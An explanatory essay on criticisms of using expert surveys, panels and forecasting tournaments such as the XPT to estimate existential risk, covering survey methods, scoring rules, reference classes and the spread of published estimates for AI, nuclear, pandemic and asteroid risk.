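# Criticisms of expert elicitation and forecasting tournaments as ways to estimate existential risk

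## How existential risk is estimated by asking people

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, and existential risk is the chance that one happens. Researchers who study it worry mostly about nuclear war, pandemics (especially engineered ones) and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and less about asteroids and supervolcanoes. Several groups have tried to estimate these risks by asking people how likely they are. Expert elicitation means asking specialists for probabilities by a set procedure, in a survey, an interview or a panel. A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people give probabilities for stated questions and the organisers score their accuracy.

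Researchers ask people to estimate existential risk because there are too few past cases to calculate it from. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from how many houses burned last year, but human extinction has never happened, and no record that humans are still around to read could show otherwise. Asteroids are a partial exception, because craters and telescope surveys give a rate for large impacts. There is much less evidence about nuclear war (two bombs in one war, and some near misses), and none about machines more capable than people. A forecaster can still pick a reference class, meaning the set of past cases from which to estimate the frequency of a new event. But treating advanced AI as one more industrial technology suggests a tiny risk, while treating it as closer to a more capable species arriving on an island suggests a large one, and we can't decide between these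 classes by counting past cases. The forecaster's estimate is therefore a subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly a person believes something will happen.

The long wait for outcomes is also a problem. Tournaments earned their reputation on questions whose outcomes became known within a year or two, soon enough to show who forecast well. Most people who answer a question about 2100 today will be dead before the outcome is known, and forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock conceded this in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), calling tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of usable forecasts in this field because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock still helped run a large tournament on existential risk a few months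 later.

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, defends asking people on practical grounds. In the project's *FAQ* on its survey methods, she argues that policy already rests on guesses about the future. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, even if it never writes the guess down. Grace would rather use a trustworthy quantitative model where one exists. Where none does, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever has to decide, though she sees little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable.

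### Surveys of AI researchers

In a one-off survey, the organisers write to many specialists, each specialist answers alone, and nobody scores the answers afterwards. The best-known series of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run in 2016 (352 respondents), 2022 (738), 2023 (2,778) and 2024 (1,580). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists these counts.

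The respondents are people who publish AI research, and they need no forecasting record or special interest in catastrophe. For the 2023 edition of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, everyone who had published at six leading AI venues and whose contact details it could find. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that it would not especially attract people who worry about extinction. AI Impacts paid respondents (Grace mentions $50 each) and sent many reminders, and 15% of those it contacted took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that edition, covers the pace of AI progress as well as the dangers, so extinction was one topic among several.

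Grace's team randomly assigns respondents to different versions of many questions. This lets the team ask more questions in total and check whether wording changes the answers. It has also caused some confusion about how many respondents skipped questions. In 2023, nearly everyone answered one of three related questions, but only about a quarter answered the one about extinction within a hundred years, because the rest were given one of the other two.

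In the general version, respondents were asked how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would end in human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In 2023, 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so a minority who say 50% or 90% pull it far above the median, while those who say 0.1% barely lower it. News stories quote both figures, and a reader who doesn't know which one is being quoted can be off by a factor of three.

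Median probabilities for a set of mutually exclusive outcomes need not add up to 100%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports how respondents to the survey's first edition, in 2016, divided their probability among five long-run outcomes of machine intelligence at human level or above. The median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad (for example, human extinction). These add up to 80% because each median was taken separately, and possibly no single researcher gave all five answers. Likewise, a table of the "median expert's" views on several risks may not match the views of any one expert.

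AI Impacts surveyed researchers for the fourth edition in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The fullest press account is in Hungarian, Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance and 26% gave them at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents put the figure at 1% or less. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2047 a year earlier.

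The median doubled in a year, which probably overstates how much opinions changed. People answer such questions in round numbers, often 5% or 10%, so the median tends to stay at one of these and then jump to the other. Because only 51% of respondents answered 10% or above, a slightly less worried sample would have put the pooled median back below 10%. The mean, which does not jump in this way, rose by about two percentage points. The share of invited people who took part also fell by a third between the two editions, so some of the change may come from who replied.

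The question behind the 10% figure covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and its general version sets no date. An estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 covers fewer outcomes and a limited period, so it should be lower even if the same person gives both.

### Panels

A structured panel questions its members more than once, or has them follow an agreed procedure that would be impractical in a mass mailing. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which also runs tournaments, has one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Every month FRI questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with good records. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Because the panel is ongoing, FRI can see whether opinion changes as AI develops, and some of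 the questions resolve soon enough for FRI to check the answers.

The Delphi study is an older form of panel. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applied the method to 272 experts and 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts rated severity and likelihood only for risks they had expertise in, a sensible restriction that the mass surveys lack. Then every expert picked the three risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth by worry but twentieth by severity, so the result depends a good deal on which of these two reasonable questions the experts are asked.

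### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which it designed to learn more from participants than a questionnaire could. The tournament brought together domain experts and superforecasters. The domain experts had specialist knowledge of a risk such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third decided when the two disagreed. The superforecasters were generalists who had ranked near the top in earlier tournaments on mostly geopolitical questions about events up to about two years away.

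The tournament had 169 participants. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the institute reverses these numbers elsewhere. The difference is too small to matter for the results.

The participants faced 172 questions. Some asked for the probability of extinction or of a global catastrophe, which the XPT defined as an event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years. Many others had nearer dates, so that FRI could later compare accuracy over two years, eight years and longer. One asked how many international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths officials would declare by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups expected about two.

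Participants first forecast alone. FRI then put them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, where they could compare and debate their forecasts. Next, it combined the two groups in mixed teams, so that a pandemic specialist who had said 5% and a generalist who had said 0.1% had to explain their forecasts to each other. Throughout, participants wrote short rationales for their forecasts, which they could revise until 31 October.

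In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one tournament participant reported finding a note that his first forecast on a single pandemic question had taken about 90 minutes. He remembered his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter said the discussion took place in comment threads, with people writing at different times. Still, 90 minutes is far more than a survey respondent spends on one question. Grace puts the whole AI Impacts questionnaire at about 15 minutes.

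The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paid forecasters for accuracy on questions that would resolve in time, and for rationales that persuaded others and improved their forecasts. For questions that would not resolve in time, it used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts.

These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
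|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The first two rows come from FRI's announcement. Readers of the full results posted the nuclear figures beneath it, along with a superforecaster median of 0.01% for extinction by an engineered pathogen.

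FRI reported that, measured in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The gap is 2.6 points on extinction from AI and half a point on extinction from nuclear war. The ratios, though, are nearly the same. The experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. People who work with very small probabilities usually think in ratios, and on that measure the disagreement is not specific to AI. FRI also found that participants who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear risk, which fits this interpretation.

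Estimates also disagree about which risks are larger. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at one thirtieth of the risk from engineered pandemics. The two sets of estimates are not strictly comparable, because Ord's cover all existential catastrophes, not just extinction, and a slightly different century. But neither difference looks big enough to explain the reversal.

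The published medians came with confidence intervals, and a commenter remarked on how narrow they were. For superforecasters on total extinction risk, the upper end was only twice the lower. Another commenter explained that the interval measures how precisely the tournament located the group's median, not how unsure each forecaster was. If 80 people each privately felt that their number might be wrong by a factor of a hundred, the interval could still be narrow if enough of them wrote down 1%.

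*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the tournament's results, reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

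### What it means to score a forecast

If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, whether it happens doesn't show that the forecast was right or wrong. One way to judge accuracy is to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about 10% happen. Checking this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known, so it can't be done with one. If a forecaster gave 10% to each of a hundred events, about ten should have occurred, and thirty would suggest poor calibration.

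Calibration is also not enough to make a forecaster useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Tournament organisers therefore want a score that rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The median expert's forecast of a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 would score (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 if no catastrophe happens by then and (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 if one does. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time.

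The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and takes minus its natural logarithm. Lower is again better. If there is no catastrophe, the expert had given that outcome 80%, and her score is −ln 0.80 = 0.22. If there is one, she had given it 20%, and the score is −ln 0.20 = 1.61. Here are both scores for the expert's 20% and the superforecaster's 9%:

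| Forecast | Brier, no catastrophe | Brier, catastrophe | Log, no catastrophe | Log, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.040 | 0.640 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 9% | 0.008 | 0.828 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

The superforecaster scores slightly better if the century passes without a catastrophe and worse if one occurs. The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most for forecasters who are nearly certain. Someone who says 0% and turns out wrong gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but good forecasts on other questions can still improve her average. Her logarithmic score is infinite, so no later forecast can offset it. The choice of rule therefore matters for very unlikely events. If such an event occurs, a forecast of one in a million gets twice the logarithmic penalty of a forecast of one in a thousand, but almost the same Brier score.

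Both are proper scoring rules. Under such a rule a forecaster expects the best score by reporting her true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Suppose she believes the event has probability *q* and reports *p*. She expects a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on what she reports. The first is never negative and is zero only when *p* = *q*, so she gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. The same is true of the logarithmic score. Her expected score under that rule is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and setting its slope with respect to *p* to zero again gives *p* = *q*.

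A rule that scores forecasters by the gap between probability and outcome, without squaring it, fails this test. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% and reports a probability *p* expects a penalty of 0.2(1 − *p*) + 0.8*p*, or 0.2 + 0.6*p*, so she does best by reporting zero. Under that rule, everyone who thought a catastrophe less likely than not would report zero, and the organisers would learn nothing more about how large they thought the risk was.

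A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to report their beliefs honestly, but it cannot make those beliefs accurate. It also provides no incentive until the outcome can be determined.

Some critics of expert elicitation and forecasting tournaments argue that the estimates are opinion, not knowledge, and that skill at predicting the next year or two may not carry over to the next eighty. Others doubt that anyone can show that forecasts of rare or unprecedented events are well calibrated, or note that answers shift considerably with the wording, the scale and the numbers people have already seen. Critics also object to who takes part and to the proxies used in place of a real outcome, and some question whether a single probability should guide policy at all.

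## Whether the numbers are knowledge or opinion

The most direct case that these estimates are opinion comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask what a forecaster could offer to someone who doubts her number. Their argument has four steps:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability by how often similar things have happened, by a theory from which the probability follows, or by her own judgement.
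2. Nothing that has happened is similar enough to extinction by AI to supply a frequency.
3. No theory of AI development supplies a probability either.
4. Judgement needs a frequency or a theory to work on, and without either it is guesswork.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that published probabilities of extinction by AI are guesses, however clever the people who made them. They allow that a good record on other questions can be a reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain her forecast, but they think no existing record is relevant to extinction. They rate the XPT as the best exercise of its kind so far and don't mind people forecasting extinction as an academic activity, but they object to governments restricting what people may do on the basis of such numbers.

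Some of the people who supplied the numbers would accept much of this criticism. Aird (2020) collected published estimates of existential risk in a database, along with the estimators' warnings. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said of one figure, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number", and expected to give different numbers if asked again. James Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% in a critique of Ord's *The Precipice*, but he didn't think anyone had enough information for a sensible estimate and gave his mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. Ord told readers not to treat his figures as precise and said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude, though even that is a lot to claim to know about something without precedent.

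### Why asteroids are different

Narayanan and Kapoor's main contrast is with asteroid impacts, where they think we can estimate the risk properly. The estimate has two parts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and from these they work out how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises. They then extend the relationship to impacts larger than any they have observed. Separately, they use data from nuclear weapons tests, plus some physical assumptions, to estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. For a rare event, the two parts combine like this:

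chance of catastrophe in a century ≈ 100 × (impacts per year above the threshold size) × (chance that such an impact causes a catastrophe).

If impacts above the threshold came once in ten million years (an invented figure), the chance of one in a century would be about 1 in 100,000. Mathias, Wheeler and Dotson, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, built a fuller version of this calculation. Their model takes published impact rates, generates many impact scenarios by randomly sampling uncertain quantities such as the asteroid's properties, and calculates the damage in each.

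The last term in the formula is much weaker than the others. In a conference presentation, Mathias (2019) described the standard way of modelling an impact's global effects as resting completely on assumptions, with no specific physics behind it. It has to stand in for everything from disrupted regional weather to human extinction. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, found that studies concentrate on the physical and environmental side and leave out some human consequences altogether. For example, a government might mistake the explosion for a nuclear attack and start a war. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that we have no reliable way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid. (titotal is a pseudonymous blogger, sceptical of most existential risk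 estimates.)

Even the best case, asteroid risk, involves a good deal of judgement, but the measured frequency of impacts limits how far bad judgement can distort the estimate. However pessimistic someone is about famine after an impact, the chance that a large asteroid wipes us out can't be higher than the chance that one hits. The limit is not exact, because the threshold size is also uncertain and smaller asteroids are more common. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gives a best estimate of about 3 kilometres across for the threshold, and notes that a widely used figure of 91 deaths a year is based on a significantly lower one. Still, the impact record can't support an estimate of 10% risk this century. Estimates of AI risk include no measured quantity that limits them in this way.

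A large data set isn't enough to provide such a limit. titotal tried the same extrapolation with terrorism, using a list of over 13,000 attacks over fifty years. The death tolls follow a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a chance of about 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the line has to extend another seven. The line's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the estimate by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion.

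### How far the problem extends beyond AI

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". They rank events by how useful past cases are for predicting them. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one, and an insurer's estimate of someone's accident risk might change by 20% depending on the data chosen, which is good enough to set a premium. Past cases are less useful for political events. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, but Tetlock points out that a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction by AI a much harder case. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for it, but they think none of these helps predict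 whether we will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They are probably right about those two questions. But if the difference is one of degree, we should give even a poor reference class a little weight, and the claim that we have no frequencies is too strong. No past technology has caused human extinction, which is a reason to start from a low number, but it isn't enough to choose between 0.01% and 5%.

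The available theories are also weak, and their results depend almost entirely on their assumptions. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, and then assuming how much computation a brain does. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this leaves out whether anyone would lose control of such an AI. Another theory, the doomsday argument, covers extinction from every cause. It treats you as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. You then have a 95% chance of not being among the first 5%, in which case the final total is at most 20 times the number born so far. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reports that writers have used versions of this argument to support anything from a chance below 2.5% that humanity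 dies out within 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it does so within a century.

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war have somewhat more evidence behind them than estimates of AI risk, because nuclear war has a history. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* nonetheless describes assessments of its likelihood as largely intuitive, with answers that range from zero to certainty. A short record is a poor guide to a rare event. If something has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, the chance of a hundred years without it is 0.996^100, or 67%, so someone who only counted past cases would put the risk at zero about two times out of three. Near misses can help, and researchers have used them to study nuclear war, but someone has to judge how close each one came to war.

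Pandemics have a longer record, but experts disagree about them, if anything, even more. Beard and colleagues describe two published estimates of the chance that research on modified flu viruses starts a global pandemic. Both use the same model, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes, yet their results differ by a factor of more than ten million.

Aird's database allows a rough comparison across risks. Pamlin and Armstrong, in a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, and Ord, in 2020, both estimated the chance of extinction or permanent collapse within about a century.

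| Cause | Pamlin and Armstrong | Ord | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 0.00013% | 0.0001% | 1.3 |
| Climate change | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Nuclear war | 0.005% | 0.1% | 20 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.00003% | 0.01% | about 300 |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.0001% | 3% | 30,000 |
| AI | 0–10% | 10% | no fixed ratio |

Two sets of estimates are a small sample, and their agreement on asteroids may only show that both drew on the same science. But they agree less on supervolcanoes than on nuclear war, even though supervolcanoes have a geological record. If the argument about reference classes and theories works against AI estimates, it also works against most of the other estimates in this table. Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as the exception among existential risks.

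### Whether judgement contains hidden knowledge

People often know more than they can explain, so a forecaster who can't justify her number might still be right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that intuitive reasoning is hard to put into words, but they argue that it still needs evidence. They looked for evidence in the explanations that XPT participants wrote, and found few quantitative models and a lot of speculation that anyone could have produced. Participants speculated, for example, that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or that it might go into space for resources and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasters' hunches are no more credible than anyone else's.

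This argument seems hasty, because a written rationale shows only what a person could put into words in the time available and may leave out some of her reasons. A good interviewer can sometimes draw out more. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many of them denied that this could happen. Manheim challenged them to give a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then asked what properties such a disease would need. After that he got useful answers and a reasonable degree of agreement. One expert still thought it impossible, but could now explain that he expected public health measures always to stop such a pandemic in time, which others can check against past outbreaks. It is less clear what the same questioning could draw from an expert on AI, because there are no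 comparable past events to check the answers against.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that careful forecasters can't avoid guessing. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks that an estimate of a very unlikely catastrophe has to include the chance that the analysis itself is mistaken. Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million. There is a one in a thousand chance that the model is badly wrong, and in that case the risk is one in a hundred. The total is then

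0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or eleven in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the guess about the model, and no model can supply the probability that it is itself wrong. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every very small risk that anyone has modelled, asteroids included. It can't be a special reason to distrust estimates about AI.

### How far apart the estimates are

Within each group in the XPT, estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction by 2100 varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more, a 48-fold difference. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, and their 25th percentile is too close to zero to read from the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the experts' 12% is at least 100 times the superforecasters' 25th percentile.

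Individual estimates differ far more than the medians of the two groups, AI experts and superforecasters. Among superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. titotal reports that AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within about five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The gap between the groups' medians shrinks as the period gets longer. For extinction by AI by 2030, the experts' median was about 200 times the superforecasters'. It was 36 times as high for 2050 and 8 times as high for 2100. Estimates of nuclear risk vary a little less, but still by several orders of magnitude.

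titotal suggests several reasons for spread on this scale. One is that the question has no natural limits. Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it lies somewhere between ten thousand and a billion or so, which bounds the error. Nothing similar bounds the chance that bioterrorism causes extinction by 2050. Another reason is that people often reach their answers by multiplying the chances of several steps, and the errors multiply too. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of the Republican nomination, because he saw six stages ahead and gave Trump even odds at each (one half multiplied by itself six times is 1 in 64). But a candidate who survives the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones, and Trump won. An estimate of AI risk may have as many steps, and nobody knows how closely they depend on one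 another.

The spread in the AI experts' estimates shows that many informed people were far off, whatever the right figure is, but it doesn't show which of them were. If the available evidence supports 3%, a quarter of the experts were too high by a factor of at least four, and another quarter were too low by a factor of at least twelve. If it supports 0.1%, three quarters were too high by a factor of at least 2.5, and most of those by much more.

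Two people can reasonably give different probabilities if they know different things. Someone who has seen how a coin landed should be certain of the result, while someone who hasn't should say 50%. XPT participants had months of discussion to reduce such differences in knowledge, so these differences probably explain only part of the disagreement.

A wide spread of estimates doesn't show that the median is bad, either. A crowd can do well even when most of its members do badly, if their judgments are independent and lean slightly towards the truth. Suppose each person has a 55% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. A majority of 81 people is then right about 82% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. If each person has a 45% chance, the larger group is almost always wrong. So a large sample should make us more confident in the result only if we have reason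 to think that individuals do better than chance. Aird also warns that the published estimates are probably not very independent, since many estimators had seen one another's numbers.

### Probabilities for things that happen once

Some people go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and say that it makes no sense to give a probability to an event that can't be repeated. The blogger Scott Alexander answers them in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. His simplest point is that numbers are more precise than words. An engineer who thinks that people probably won't reach Mars by 2050 can call it "unlikely", but that word covers both a 5% chance and a 25% chance, and a space agency might plan differently for each.

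Alexander also denies that a probability has to express how much its author knows. He compares a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose results are arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The chance of heads is 50% in all three cases, though we know a great deal about the first and almost nothing about the last. People who want to know how much evidence supports a number can ask, just as they can when someone answers "no" to a question.

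Alexander's third argument is that probabilities from forecasters with a strong record are useful. If Samotsvety, one such team, gives a 17% chance that Congress impeaches a president, an oil trader will do better in the long run by acting on that number than by picking one at random. Alexander thinks we may as well call such a number the chance of the event. Public forecasts can also be useful on one-off political questions. The combined forecast on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, and some commentators had still been saying that month that it wouldn't.

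Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that assigning probabilities to unique events is fine in principle, but they object that the probabilities given for extinction by AI are very unreliable. Alexander's third argument doesn't help much against that objection. We trust Samotsvety's 17% because the team has answered many questions whose outcomes we know, and nobody has a series of known outcomes for extinction. Alexander has shown that a sentence like "the risk is 20%" means something, and perhaps that it is the best way to express an uncertain opinion, but not that 20% is a better answer than 0.2%. He does say that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about elections.

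Alexander has a stronger point about what ignorance implies. Bad evidence for a high number doesn't show that the risk is small, though some readers will take the criticisms that way. Alexander says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd are relying on things they do know, such as how long the world has lasted. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode, rejects the 50% starting point, with some reason, because the figure depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If survival is split into decline and prosperity, for example, there are three possibilities, and equal shares would put extinction at 33%.

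Knowing little about a risk doesn't justify a high estimate either. titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption in the next fifty years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. Someone who reasons the same way about AI may be making the same mistake, but we have no similar scientific estimate to check their answer against.

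In a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, one reader asked how they can be confident that restricting AI development would make matters worse if the risk is so uncertain. In the essay, they respond to a related complaint, that forecasters might be underestimating the risk, by arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers first. That argument concerns who has the burden of proof, not how large the risk is.

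### Whether better methods would help

Researchers who quantify existential risk have argued among themselves about how to do it. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) claimed that no existing estimate of the risk of human extinction rested on a rigorous method suited to the job. Beard and colleagues then reviewed the field in the journal *Futures*. Of 66 sources, 45% relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument, and this included every source on AI. The review rated ten methods informally, on a scale from very low to high. These are seven of them:

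| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Surveys that average opinions | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Delphi studies and similar panels | High/medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
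| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | High | Very low |

A fault tree breaks a disaster into the failures that could cause it, alone or together, and combines their probabilities. A Bayesian network does the same but accounts for dependence between the failures, which Silver's calculation left out. The large-scale models come from fields like climate science and epidemiology.

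In the table, Beard and colleagues rate an ordinary survey above a toy model for rigour, and a well-run panel about as high as a Bayesian network, so calculation doesn't always score higher than opinion. They reason that a simple model can hide its author's choices behind a formula, while a panel makes experts give reasons and respond to other people's. The ratings are themselves the informal judgement of a few researchers, so a reader who distrusts expert opinion won't find them decisive.

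They recommended structured panels particularly for AI, where most of the evidence came from unstructured surveys. Two years later, the XPT did much of what they asked for and still produced the spread described above. They had warned of this in their review, citing a study of sea-level rise in which Bamber and Aspinall found experts very uncertain about the key question and concluded that structured elicitation can measure uncertainty but can't remove it.

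Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied in the same journal, and GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* gives his own summary. He noticed that the methods rated well for quality were rated poorly for ease of use. He warned that people are tempted to produce a quick number to complete an analysis and then overlook its flaws. He also doubted that the numbers are always necessary, since decision-makers often learn more from the analysis behind them.

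In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted that there is a trade-off between quality and ease of use, but thought that researchers in the field could easily improve on both. According to their original review, for example, most people can learn to judge their own uncertainty reliably with a few hours of training, and writing down one's reasons and uncertainty takes little effort. Few of those who had published personal estimates had done so. The review attributes much of this to concern for reputation, because an expert who admits to being unsure looks less credible, and one who shows her reasoning makes it easier for others to find mistakes.

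Baum's institute, GCRI, takes a middle position. Its *Risk & Decision Analysis* rejects both quantifying everything and refusing to quantify anything so uncertain. It accepts numbers only where they have a sufficiently rigorous basis. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that estimates of AI risk lack such a basis. GCRI evidently thinks that parts of the problem can be quantified rigorously enough, since it has applied its methods mainly to AI and nuclear war.

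## Whether success on short-range questions carries over

Superforecasters have done measurably better than other people on questions that resolve within a year or two. The case for giving extra weight to their estimates of extinction risk depends on whether the same skill works on risks that play out over a century.

Researchers disagree about whether accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) describe two views in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Sceptics consider long-range forecasts of world politics hopeless, while others think accuracy declines as forecasts reach further ahead, but faster on some subjects than on others. Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier research to estimate that selecting superforecasters improves accuracy by 25 to 40%, but that research covers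 only short-range forecasts.

The essay *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* explains why skill at short-range questions might not carry over to long-range ones. A forecast for next year depends on several conditions, any of which may change. Over a longer period there are so many conditions that keeping track of them seems futile, and the forecasts read more like an opinion poll. This is a good argument against trying to predict who will be the American president in 25 years, but a weaker one against estimates of accumulated risk. Tetlock and colleagues compare such estimates to those of a structural engineer, who can't predict when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how quickly the risk rises with the slope and soil type. Estimating extinction risk may be more like the engineer's task than like predicting a president, so we have to look at how well forecasters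 have actually done.

### How the XPT forecasters have done so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. In scores the Forecasting Research Institute published that September, the most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. This gap was not statistically significant.

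FRI's sample of educated members of the public from outside the tournament scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. So the participants had some advantage, but it could just as easily have come from knowledge or effort as from a talent for forecasting.

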